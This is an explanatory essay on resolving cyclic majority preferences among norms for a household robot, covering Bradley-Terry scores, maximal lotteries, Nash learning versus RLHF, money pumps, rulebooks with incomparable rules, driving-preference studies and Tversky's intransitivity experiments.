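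Suppose the robot cannot come at night, so it must either go in now, which breaks P, or wait until tomorrow, which breaks F. It waits, because the penalty is 4.88 for breaking F and 4.98 for breaking P. F has the lower penalty even though it outranks P with a probability of 60%, because F has a 23% chance of being the least important norm, while P almost certainly isn't. If each place weighs three times as much as the one below it, instead of twice, the penalties are 14.7 for F and 14.1 for P, and the robot goes in. The decision therefore depends on the designer's choice of scale, even though the demonstrators' rankings gave a clear, if not certain, answer about which norm matters more.

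Comparing averages is still safer than following the more probable side of each pair. For the three people in the flat, with φ = 1/2, the posterior gives a probability of 5/9 to each of P above N, N above F, and F above P. These pairwise probabilities form a cycle again, although every ranking in the distribution is consistent. The expected costs of the three norms are equal, so comparing them gives the robot a tie rather than a cycle.

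### One score per norm

The **Bradley-Terry model** is a more common way to turn comparisons into probabilities. It gives every norm a score r and assumes that a person puts A above B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The usual method chooses the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. With these scores, each norm's expected number of wins equals its actual number, since otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit.

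When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the scores rank the norms by total wins. This can be shown by adding an imaginary comparison of each norm with itself, counted as half a win and half a loss. The expected wins of a norm with score t are then the sum of its chances against each of the four norms, including itself. This sum is the same increasing function of t for every norm, so more wins mean a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo and gives a general version of the result, in which the order by score is the Borda order.

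In the running example, N wins 13 of its 21 comparisons, P wins 12, F wins 11 and C wins 6. The order is therefore NPFC, with scores of about 0.38, 0.23, 0.08 and −0.69. These scores imply quite different pairwise shares from those in the data:

| Priority | Demonstrators who hold it | Share implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| P over N | 71% | 46% |
| P over C | 71% | 71% |
| N over C | 100% | 74% |
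| N over F | 57% | 57% |
| C over F | 57% | 32% |
| F over P | 71% | 46% |

The model's shares are close on two pairs and about 25 percentage points too low on the other four, which form the cycle from P to N to C to F and back to P. Zwicker's method separated this cycle from the rest of the profile and measured its strength as 3.5 out of seven votes. A margin of that size moves a share by 25 points, so the model fits the rest of the profile but omits the cycle.

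Any model with one score per norm has to do something like this, because scores, like the learned weights, cannot form a cycle. In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over B are exp(r_A − r_B), so if we multiply the odds around any cycle, the scores cancel and the product is always one. In the data, the product for P over N, N over F and F over P is (5/2) × (4/3) × (5/2), or about 8.3. More data of the same sort would leave this gap unchanged.

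The order also depends on which norms are on the list. Without C, F wins eight comparisons, P seven and N six, so the order is FPN. Adding C, which everyone ranks directly below N, reverses the order of the other three. Halpern and colleagues discuss the same problem in language models, where many of the compared responses paraphrase one answer and the number of paraphrases can change the scores.

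Real data add two further problems. First, Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, P and N would tie with two wins each, and C and F with one. Second, some conflicts arise more often than others. If F and P came into conflict three times as often as any other pair, with the same five-to-two split, the model would put F above P instead of below it. The total-wins result would no longer apply, and the order would partly depend on how often the residents were in the hall.

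### Choosing at random: maximal lotteries

Suppose instead that there is no correct order and the robot has to choose between conflicting wishes. A lottery assigns each norm a probability of being chosen as the top priority. A **maximal lottery** is one that no norm or other lottery beats in expected margin. A maximal lottery always exists, even when there is no Condorcet winner and every norm loses to some other norm. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty.

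The proof uses a game in which two players each name a norm without knowing the other's choice, and the player whose norm wins the majority vote receives its margin from the other. A player who always names P loses to an opponent who always names F, and every other fixed choice can be beaten in the same way, so a good player has to randomise. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some random strategy never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. The probabilities in this strategy are the maximal lottery, and a computer can find them quickly by linear programming, even for long lists of norms.

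For the seven demonstrators we can work them out by hand. Let p, n, c and f be the probabilities of P, N, C and F. The lottery must have an expected margin of at least zero against each norm:

- against P: 3f − 3n − 3c ≥ 0, so f is at least n + c
- against F: n + c − 3p ≥ 0, so n + c is at least 3p
- against N: 3p − 7c − f ≥ 0, so 3p is at least f + 7c

Together these conditions imply f ≥ n + c ≥ 3p ≥ f + 7c, so c must be zero and n = f = 3p. Since the probabilities sum to one, P gets 1/7, N and F get 3/7 each, and C gets zero. This lottery has an expected margin of 3 against C, so the remaining condition also holds.

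In a cycle of three, each norm's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. P gets the least because N beats F by only one vote. If that vote went the other way, F would beat both other norms and P would get zero probability.

In the hall, the robot must decide which norm to break, so the designer can apply the same method to the three actions instead of to the top norms. A resident who puts P above N would rather the robot broke N than P, so every arrow reverses, and reversing a cycle of three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The robot enters at once with probability 1/7, comes back at night with probability 3/7, and waits until tomorrow with probability 3/7. When only two actions are possible, it always does what the majority prefers.

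### What the lottery guarantees

The main argument for maximal lotteries is a theorem by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. It concerns two conditions:

**Population-consistency** requires that if two groups of people both accept the same lottery, the combined group also accepts it. This is a slightly weaker form of the reinforcement condition in the argument for Kemeny's rule.

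**Composition-consistency** concerns variants of the same option, which everyone ranks next to each other. Adding variants must not change the probability of any other option, and the variants must divide their combined probability as they would if they were the only options. N and C are variants. Together they get 3/7, all of which goes to N because everyone prefers N to C. Splitting the noise norm therefore doesn't affect F or P, whereas under Slater's rule it moved F from a three-way tie to last place.

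Brandl and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule meets both conditions, even if ties are allowed, and that the only probabilistic rule that does is the one that returns all maximal lotteries. They also require a rule to respond continuously to changes in the electorate, follow a unanimous preference when there are two options, and almost always return a single lottery. If two lotteries are acceptable, any mixture of them must be too. With an odd number of voters who rank everything strictly, the maximal lottery is always unique.

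The original proof describes a profile by fractions of the electorate rather than numbers of voters. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the theorem to finite electorates and show that it requires infinitely many possible options. If only five options could ever exist, for example, another rule would meet both conditions but sometimes return lotteries that are not maximal. A household robot has a short list of norms, so the theorem supports maximal lotteries here only if the designer wants a rule that would still work however many norms she added.

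The theorem allows some odd results. Suppose one of the three people who rank FPNC changes her mind and now ranks NCFP. N has risen from third place to first in her ranking, but its probability stays at 3/7. P, which she now ranks last, rises from 1/7 to 3/7, and F falls from 3/7 to 1/7. She would get a better result by still reporting her old ranking.

The probabilities can also change sharply when one ranking changes. The switch from PNCF to PFNC that removes the cycles would raise F's probability from 3/7 to one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds the same sensitivity to slight changes in the mix of people and proposes a variant that optimises for the worst case over a range of plausible populations. With only seven demonstrators, that range would have to be wide.

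Random dictatorship is a simpler lottery that avoids the incentive to misreport. The robot draws one demonstrator at random and follows her ranking, which gives FPNC with probability 3/7 and PNCF and NCFP with probability 2/7 each. A theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that this is the only rule under which nobody can gain by lying and no option is chosen when everyone prefers another. However, it randomises almost all the time. If five people in six want the same norm first, random dictatorship still picks another norm one time in six, while the maximal lottery always picks the majority's choice.

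### Nash learning in language models

Most of the recent interest in maximal lotteries comes from training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns a Bradley-Terry score for each response, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the transitivity that these scores impose as a decisive disadvantage.

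Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of responses is tied, a reward model can represent the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. The model only has to score response x above response y whenever a majority prefers x, whatever the size of the majority. Without a cycle, numbering the responses from worst to best gives such scores. A Bradley-Terry model can still fail in this case, because it is also fitted to the sizes of the majorities.

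*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed a method without scores. A neural network learns the probability that people prefer one response to another, and training looks for a policy (a probability distribution over responses) that does at least as well as any rival policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this policy is the maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two responses pick either one equally often. The share of people who prefer x to y is one half plus the margin divided by twice the number of people, so replacing margins with shares rescales the game's payoffs and adds a constant, which doesn't change the best strategies.

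According to Liu and colleagues, when there is no Condorcet winner, such a policy spreads its probability over at least three responses, all in the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. The policy may leave out some members of the group. In the running example, all four norms belong to the group, but C gets zero probability.

They also show how the probability of a Condorcet winner falls as the number of responses n grows, provided no response is too much more popular than the rest. With seven people, it falls roughly in proportion to n^(−3/4), so ten thousand times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about a thousand times less likely. Their simulations match the predicted rate. They conclude that Nash learning is likely to preserve minority preferences, whereas fully optimised RLHF tends to settle on one response.

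That conclusion seems too generous. Nash learning randomises because the majorities are circular, not because a minority exists. If 51% of people put the same response first, the policy gives it every time, however strongly the other 49% disagree. The results are also for training without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and that penalty keeps some variety under both methods.

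Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small experiment. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from simulated populations. They trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method designed to approach the maximal lottery.

| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Maximal-lottery method |
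|---|---|---|
| 2 people: red, green, blue; 3 people: blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
| The same people without green | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| 3 people in a cycle | always one colour (green in this run) | each colour about a third of the time |

In the first population, three of the five people put blue first, but red wins seven comparisons in total and blue wins six, so RLHF favours red. In the cyclic population, all three colours win equally often, and chance variation in training determines which one the model repeats.

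The methods behaved as the theory predicts in the experiment, but this is weak evidence of their practical value. The experiment used one prompt with three colours as the possible answers, and the self-play method looked up the simulated preferences in the dataset instead of learning them with a neural network. To help training, Maura-Rivero and colleagues made a tenth of every batch a uniform sample of the three colours. In practice, a preference model would have to estimate preferences between responses that nobody had compared, and it could easily create or miss a cycle.

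Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that maximal lotteries are robust to irrelevant alternatives, but the second row supports a narrower conclusion, because blue is a Condorcet winner with or without green. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a case with a cycle, in which adding a third option raises another option's probability from zero to one third. With the seven demonstrators, adding F to P and N likewise raises N's probability from zero to 3/7.

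### Should chance decide which norm applies?

Many people will feel that a robot should not decide by lot whether to respect their privacy. Norms let people plan, but a resident who works in the hall cannot tell from a probability of 1/7 whether the robot will come in. She can also reasonably ask for a justification. She might accept "most of you preferred this" even if she disagrees, but "the draw came out this way" does not explain why her privacy mattered less today than yesterday.

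The reply is that a fixed rule is also arbitrary in a cycle, and the same person loses out every time. In the flat, any fixed ranking puts one of the three norms last, though the profile gives no reason to choose that one. A lottery gives each person's wishes the same chance. Brandl and colleagues note that ancient Athens chose officials by lot and saw this as a mark of democracy. They also stress that maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, so chance decides only where the majorities conflict.

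I think the reply succeeds for small decisions that recur, such as cleaning the hall. Brandl and colleagues similarly accept that lotteries would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but suggest them for a group that decides every day where to have lunch. Over many days the draws average out, so a person who dislikes risk has little to fear.

For such decisions, the designer can often drop the randomness and keep the fairness. Brandl and colleagues note that one can also read the probabilities as shares of time. The robot could enter the hall on one day of the week, come at night on three, and leave the cleaning for the next day on the other three. This schedule would match the proportions of the maximal lottery, and the residents could plan around it. It answers both the complaint about unpredictability and the demand for a reason, because people readily accept "it was your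 turn" as a reason.

A schedule does not help when the conflict is rare, because there may be no second occasion to make up for the first. If the conflict is also grave, as when the robot must either wake a seriously ill resident or miss a delivery of medicine, an equal chance beforehand is poor compensation for the person who loses. The posterior is the better tool if the residents would agree after reflection, because the robot can then take the action with the lowest expected loss. If they would still disagree, the robot should ask them, or the designer should settle the case in advance.

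Lotteries also fail when people can try again. Suppose a language model permits a borderline request with probability 3/7, drawing afresh each time. A user who asks five times has a 94% chance of getting permission at least once, so the people who wanted the model to refuse have in effect lost. The developer could draw once and keep the result, but the winning side would then get its way permanently. Choosing between responses at random is much easier to defend when they are all good answers to a question of taste, such as a favourite colour.

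## Leaving the cycle unbroken: ties, partial orders and context

Kemeny and Slater rankings remove a cycle by overruling a majority, and a lottery settles it by chance. A designer can also keep the circular majorities as they are. The usual argument against this is short:

1. A robot must act in every conflict between norms.
2. To act in every conflict, it needs a complete order of the norms.
3. The designer must therefore break every cycle.

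The first premise is hard to deny because doing nothing is also a way of acting. For example, a robot that stays in its dock while the hall gets dirty breaks F, the norm to finish on time. The second premise is much weaker than it looks.

### When pairs are enough

If only two norms conflict, the robot only needs to know which one the majority ranks higher. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*, cite May's theorem, which shows that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets a few weak conditions. Nearly all common voting rules give the same result as majority rule in that case. The seven demonstrators' priorities among P (occupied rooms), N (noise at night), C (noise during calls) and F give six majorities, one for each pair. The robot can store these in a table, which works even though they contain a cycle.

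When two norms conflict, the table follows the majority more closely than any ranking can. If the robot can only come at night or wait until tomorrow, it waits, as four of the seven prefer, but under the Kemeny ranking FPNC it would come at night. If it can only go in now or wait, it goes in, as five prefer, but under the Slater ranking PNCF it would wait.

Someone who believes in a true order of norms can reply that at least one majority in every cycle must be wrong, and that the votes on other pairs are evidence about which one. That is how the Mallows model could put F slightly ahead of N, although four people in seven disagreed. The table is therefore better suited to a designer who wants to follow the residents' wishes than to one who is looking for the correct order.

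The table gives no clear answer when the robot's options involve more than two norms. If people are in the hall all day, a majority will prefer another plan to whichever one the robot chooses. Such cases may be common outside the home. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) scored simulated drives against 14 driving rules. The average drive broke four, although the traffic scenarios were chosen to force trade-offs.

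Even here, the designer may not need a ranking. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) discusses Johan Gustafsson's argument that a person with cyclic preferences can't make a satisfactory choice from three options, because whichever she picks, she will prefer another. Levy replies that this assumes her preferences between pairs determine what she prefers when all three are available. She could use a different procedure for the larger choice.

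The same holds for a group. If the seven residents vote for their favourite plan, three choose the night plan, two choose going in and two choose waiting. The designer could adopt the night plan for this conflict and keep the table for all the others. Four residents would still rather wait than have the robot come at night, but whichever plan the designer chose, a majority would prefer another.

### Money pumps

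Cycles also cause trouble when a robot makes several decisions in a row. Suppose that it plans each morning to go into the hall, and that it can change the plan by sending all the residents a message, which is a slight nuisance to everyone. It compares its current plan with one alternative at a time:

- Five of the seven would rather it came at night than went in, so it switches to the night.
- Four would rather it waited until tomorrow than came at night, so it switches to waiting.
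- Five would rather it went in than waited, so it switches back to going in.

The robot has returned to its first plan after sending three messages. Every resident would have preferred the same plan without the messages, and nothing stops the robot from repeating the cycle.

This is a money pump. According to Levy, the argument first appeared in a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which a department head charges a job candidate a small fee for each swap between posts. Philosophers use it to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. None of the residents has cyclic preferences, so the argument doesn't show that any of them is irrational. But a robot that follows the majority at each step can still leave all of them worse off.

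One reply is that the robot should look ahead. Suppose it knows it will have only these three opportunities to change its plan. At the last one, it would switch from waiting to going in, so switching to waiting at the second would lead to going in. The majority prefers the night plan to going in, so the robot stops at the night plan after one message. Reasoning from the last decision to the first is called backward induction.

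Foresight doesn't help in every sequence, however. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an "Upfront Money Pump", which we can adapt to the robot:

1. At eight o'clock it can commit itself to going in by sending a message.
2. If it doesn't, at nine it can commit itself to waiting until tomorrow.
3. If it has made neither commitment, at ten it chooses between coming at night and going in.

At ten the robot would choose the night. So at nine it would be choosing between waiting and the night, and it would wait. At eight it is in effect choosing between going in with a message and waiting, so it sends the message. It could have gone in without a message by declining both commitments and then going in at ten.

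Earlier versions of the argument needed more assumptions. The pump in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) requires an exploiter who persists in the attempt. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) raise the concern that backward induction assumes an agent would trust her own future rationality even after acting irrationally. The upfront version avoids this assumption because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. The concern matters less for a robot, because its designer can read in the program what it would do at ten o'clock.

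Another reply is to choose a plan and stick to it. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this for rational agents because it holds that a choice should depend only on the options still open. A robot following a plan to go in without a message would have to go in at ten, even though five residents would by then prefer it to come at night. People may also find it hard to stick to a plan, but a designer can program a robot to do so.

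It is hard to decide which plan the robot should stick to. Suppose the designer lets it switch plans but forbids it to return to one it has left. If it starts with going in, it ends up waiting. If it starts with coming at night, it ends up going in, and if it starts with waiting, it ends up coming at night. So whoever sets the starting plan controls the result. It is better to compare all three complete plans once, using a method the residents have accepted. The money pump is therefore a good reason to make one decision per task, but that decision is the three-way choice described above, and it doesn't require ranking all the norms.

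### Merging the cycle into one level

A designer who wants some general structure can treat the norms in a cycle as equals. In a directed graph, a strongly connected component is a set of items, as large as possible, in which every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. When every pair of norms has a majority favoring one over the other, the components always form a ranking, so each can become a priority level. The robot applies strict priority between levels and trades norms off by weight within a level.

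Giving norms equal rank does not determine how to weight them against each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) associates rules of equal importance with weighted methods. But if going in breaks only P, waiting breaks only F, and neither rule is above the other, the two outcomes are incomparable under the rulebook definition given earlier. To get a trade-off, the designer has to replace the merged norms with a single rule whose violation score is their weighted sum.

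In the running example, one cycle runs through every norm, so all four merge. The majorities then decide nothing, not even the order of N and C, on which everyone agrees. The weights decide everything, and they depend on how the designer turns rankings into numbers. Suppose she gives each place in a ranking a number and adds these up over the seven demonstrators:

| Numbers for first to last place | P | N | C | F | Plan when the hall is occupied all day |
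|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 19 | 20 | 13 | 18 | wait |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 30 | three-way tie |
| 27, 9, 3, 1 | 83 | 81 | 27 | 89 | come at night |

The table assumes that each plan breaks its norm equally badly. If one violation is less severe, that settles the tie in the middle row, so the robot would go in if it needed only a minute there. This is an advantage of merging, since the length of the visit makes no difference under a strict ranking.

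Merging works best when a cycle is small. If three norms out of 20 form a cycle and the other majorities are consistent, the list still has 18 levels. But a single contrary majority can merge all 20 norms into one level. Suppose the majorities on 189 of the 190 pairs agree with one ranking, but the last norm beats the first. Every norm in between then forms a cycle with those two. A Slater ranking would contradict only that one majority.

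Designers can limit the damage by fixing the number of levels in advance. In *Beyond Electing and Ranking*, Lang, Monnot and colleagues (2017) study rules that return a chosen structure, such as a top group of a given size, instead of a full ranking. One rule picks the group that requires the fewest changes to the majority relation, and they prove that this group consists of the options with the most majority wins. For a top group of two, the rule puts P and N above C and F. This preserves N over C and contradicts only the majority for F over P, but doing so overrules five people and partly breaks the cycle.

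### Choosing from a shortlist

A designer can also use the majorities to rule out bad options, then choose among the rest by another method. The **top cycle**, or Smith set, is the smallest group of options whose members each beat every option outside the group. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only member. Brandt and colleagues prove that several other shortlists, including the winners of Slater rankings, always lie within the top cycle.

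The top cycle for the occupied hall contains all three plans, but it would exclude some worse ones, such as vacuuming right beside someone on the phone, which breaks both P and C. If each resident judges a plan by the most important norm it breaks, and then by the next, this plan loses to going in quietly by seven to nothing, to the night plan by five to two and to waiting by four to three.

The top cycle can include too many options. If the robot could keep only one of the four norms, the top cycle would contain all four, including C, which everyone ranks below N. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a stricter test, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option if another option beats both it and everything it beats. N beats C and also beats F, the only norm that C beats, so the rule excludes C and leaves P, N and F.

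The robot still needs a way to pick from the shortlist. It could ask the residents, take turns as in the schedule described earlier, or choose the plan that uses the least battery. The battery rule will favour the same residents every time if the same plan always uses the least, even though the rule looks neutral. The shortlist's advantage is that the designer can change this second step without changing the majorities.

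### Declaring norms incomparable

Rulebooks can also leave two norms unranked. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of rules that may be incomparable. Incomparability differs from equal weight when severity changes. A shorter visit can make going in better than waiting if P and F have equal weight, but if they are incomparable, it makes no difference as long as it still breaks P.

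Recording two norms as incomparable when the majority is narrow can still leave them ranked, because priorities in a rulebook are transitive. In the running example, a designer might keep the five-to-two and unanimous priorities and record N and F as incomparable, since four to three is almost an even split. But the five-to-two priorities already place F above both N and C, so the result is the complete ranking FPNC.

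She can leave N and F unranked only if she also drops one of the five-to-two majorities. If she requires six supporters for a priority, only N over C remains, and P, N and F are incomparable with one another. With these seven people, no threshold gives anything between a full ranking and a single priority.

A robot can still act on such a sparse rulebook. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, notes that one can always extend a rulebook to a total order without contradicting any of its preferences. The best option under that order is also optimal under the original rulebook, in the sense that no other option is strictly better. The paper's planning algorithm therefore works with a total order.

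This restores a complete order, but with much less authority. Twelve rankings of the four norms are compatible with N over C. When the hall is occupied all day, the robot goes in under five of them, waits under five and comes at night under two. All three plans are optimal under the original rulebook, so the choice of extension doesn't affect optimality, but it matters a great deal to the residents, and a programmer may have made it without noticing. If a designer leaves norms incomparable, she should also specify who or what decides between them, for example by having the robot ask.

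### Splitting the cycle by context

Some cycles disappear when the designer describes the choices more fully. Levy discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. Staying at home is therefore a different outcome in the two cases, and his preferences between outcomes need not be cyclic.

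The household that ranked norms differently on weekdays and at weekends had a cycle of the same kind, which two separate rankings removed. But switching between rankings can cause new problems. Under the weekday ranking F, P, N, the robot should clean at night on Friday. At midnight, the weekend ranking P, N, F takes effect, and the robot should wait. If it starts at 11.55 p.m., it would wake people up and then leave the hall half cleaned, breaking both N and F. The designer can avoid this by applying one ranking to the whole task.

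Appealing to context can also explain too much. If we distinguish contexts finely enough, no record of choices will ever contain a cycle, and the requirement to avoid cycles will rule nothing out. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. A designer can't easily apply that test, but she can ask that the robot be able to recognise the context before it acts, and that the separate rankings predict choices that were not used to find them.

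Context can't remove the cycle in the running example, because each demonstrator has one fixed ranking. The designer could still have the robot follow each resident's own ranking in her bedroom, which would leave the cycle only in the shared rooms.

### Evidence from driving

Helou and colleagues, mostly at the self-driving company Motional, tested a rulebook with incomparable rules against people's judgments. They created 92 traffic scenarios and recruited 65 annotators through Amazon's online task marketplace. The annotators watched pairs of videos in which a car drives through the same scenario in different ways, and picked the more reasonable drive. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

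Experts had arranged the 14 rules in a rulebook without seeing these data, and the rulebook left 118 pairs of drives incomparable. In most of these pairs, the highest rules at stake were keeping clear of vehicles on the left and on the right, which the experts had not ranked against each other. In the others, neither drive broke any rule. On the pairs it could compare, the rulebook agreed with the crowd's label 78.9% of the time. The median annotator agreed with the labels 84.1% of the time, but this figure isn't limited to the same pairs, and the annotators' own answers helped determine the labels.

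To cover all the pairs, Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree wherever the rulebook gave no answer. The accuracy of this combination rose with the margin among annotators:

| Margin as a share of the answers | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 180 | 57.4% |
| 20 to 40% | 146 | 66.2% |
| 40 to 60% | 325 | 72.4% |
| 60 to 80% | 268 | 75.4% |
| 80 to 100% | 763 | 86.8% |

So some of the errors were on pairs where people were nearly evenly split. But the combination also failed on about one in eight of the clearest pairs, where at least nine annotators in ten agreed. Strict priority explains some of these failures. In one pair, a car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks the second violation as worse, and all 14 annotators disagreed with that ranking. But strict priority also guarantees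 that avoiding a collision with a pedestrian comes first, while two of the models trained on the data chose hitting a pedestrian over hitting a vehicle in one scenario.

The study can't show whether the crowd's majorities were circular, because Helou and colleagues derived the labels from Bradley-Terry scores, which can't form a cycle. The earlier limit on margins suggests that any cycles would involve the closer pairs. The published data include the number of votes for each drive, so researchers could still look for cycles.

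Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used the same data and labels in *ScenicRules* to test whether priorities depend on context. They sorted 19 rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules and road compliance, and ranked the groups instead of the individual rules. This makes the rulebook easy to adapt, so a designer can, for example, move progress above road compliance for an ambulance on duty.

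A single ranking of five groups, chosen without using the data, agreed with 80.9% of the labels. Chang and colleagues then kept the safety-critical group on top and searched for the best order of the other four in each scenario. Agreement rose to 85.08% when the search could swap only neighbouring groups, and to 85.97% when it could swap any two. Trying every possible order gave no further improvement.

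Chang and colleagues conclude that human preferences depend on context. That is plausible, but the gain from fitting a separate order to each scenario is weak evidence for it. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and a scenario has only 18 pairs on average, so the best order for each scenario will usually fit somewhat better by chance. If every pair counts equally, the gain of five percentage points is about 84 pairs, or less than one per scenario. They report no test on held-out pairs for this step, although they used one when tuning the thresholds of individual rules. An order fitted to one scenario also doesn't determine what a car should do in a new one.

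A single ranking fails as soon as people reverse one priority between two scenarios, so the gain does not show that cycles were present either. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ranking favours changing lanes to keep a distance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, so the search ranked predictable driving above keeping clear. Chang and colleagues suggest that people blamed the pedestrians for the lack of space. If so, the designer could leave the priorities alone and rewrite the clearance rule to count only the space the car itself takes away.

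## Cyclic choices by one person: testing for random error

So far, every demonstrator has had a consistent ranking, and cycles have come from combining several people's rankings. But a single person, asked about each pair of norms separately, may also put A above B, B above C and C above A. That person may really hold all three priorities, may have a consistent ranking but have answered one question by mistake, or may have changed their mind between questions. The machine has a cyclic preference to learn only in the first case.

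### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed to measure a person's inconsistency by counting **circular triads**, the sets of three items on which her choices form a cycle. We can count them from each item's number of wins, without inspecting every set. In a set without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 sets, so adding up these numbers for all items gives the number of consistent sets, and the rest are circular. In the majority table of the running example, P and N have two wins each and C and F have one each, so 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 of the four sets are consistent, and the other two are the cycles we found earlier.

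If a person chooses between each pair of norms by tossing a coin, a quarter of her triads will be circular on average, as with the coin-toss majorities earlier. Fourteen norms, the number of driving rules in Helou and colleagues' study, form 364 triads, so she would average 91 circular ones. The maximum possible is 112.

A count far below 91 therefore shows that a person isn't answering at random. To see what it should be if she has a fixed order and sometimes errs, suppose that she ranks A over B over C and gives the wrong answer on each pair with probability e, independently of the other pairs. Her answers can form a cycle in two ways:

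- She is right about A and B and about B and C, but wrong about A and C. This has probability (1 − e)²·e.
- She is wrong about A and B and about B and C, but right about A and C. This has probability e²·(1 − e).

The sum is e(1 − e)·[(1 − e) + e], which simplifies to e(1 − e). If she errs 10% of the time, 9% of her triads will be circular on average, or about 33 of the 364. If e is one half, the formula gives one quarter, the same as for someone who chooses by tossing a coin. Even with a 10% error rate, she has only about one chance in 3,200 of comparing all the pairs of 14 norms without producing a cycle, so we should expect some cycles from anyone who answers that many questions.

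The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard. Under the Boltzmann policy that Kasenberg and Scheutz use, people err less when two options differ more. Someone who is right nine times out of ten about A and B, and also about B and C, has odds of 9 to 1 on each pair and therefore 81 to 1 on A and C. The probability of a cycle is then just under 2%. A designer who doesn't know which pairs are hard can't tell whether 33 circular triads are normal or far too many.

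The number of circular triads also depends on which pair a person gets wrong. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a person who ranks 102 items, numbered 0 to 101, by number except for one pair. Reversing items 0 and 2 creates one circular triad, while reversing items 0 and 101 creates a hundred.

### Tversky's gambles

Random errors should average out if one asks a person the same questions often enough. **Weak stochastic transitivity**, a condition based on this idea, requires that if she chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time. A person with a fixed order will meet this condition as long as, for each pair, she chooses the option she ranks higher more than half the time.

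The psychologist Amos Tversky designed a set of choices to break it. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles, each of which paid a sum of money if a spinner landed on the black part of a disc:

| Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

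The cards showed the payoffs as numbers but the chances of winning only as black sectors, so people could easily overlook the difference in chances between neighbouring gambles. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbours by payoff and between gambles further apart by the chance of winning, which would produce a cycle.

Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose answers already leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. He mixed in other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers, and after each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

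The first student took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbours, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity in at least one triad, and Tversky's test rejected it at the 5% level for five of those six. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted. Boltzmann errors can't easily explain this, because they produce a cycle and its reverse equally often. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own choices had been transitive.

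The effect depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 gave the circular pattern with the original gambles. Only six did so when Tversky widened the differences in chances, and eight when he narrowed the differences in payoff.

Tversky argued that selecting the participants was harmless because he was asking whether reliable cycles can occur, not how common they are. That is fair, but we can therefore learn little about people in general from "five out of eight". If none of the ten students he sent away had cyclic preferences, the share in his original group of 18 was 28%.

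His test also used the standard reference distribution where it is not valid. When a person's choices break weak stochastic transitivity, the best-fitting probabilities that still obey the condition lie on its boundary, at exactly one half for some pairs, and the standard distribution does not hold there. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students.

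### A person who changes her order

A more basic objection is that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having a cyclic preference. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 cases out of 30. The student thinks she is irrational, but she always chooses the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days.

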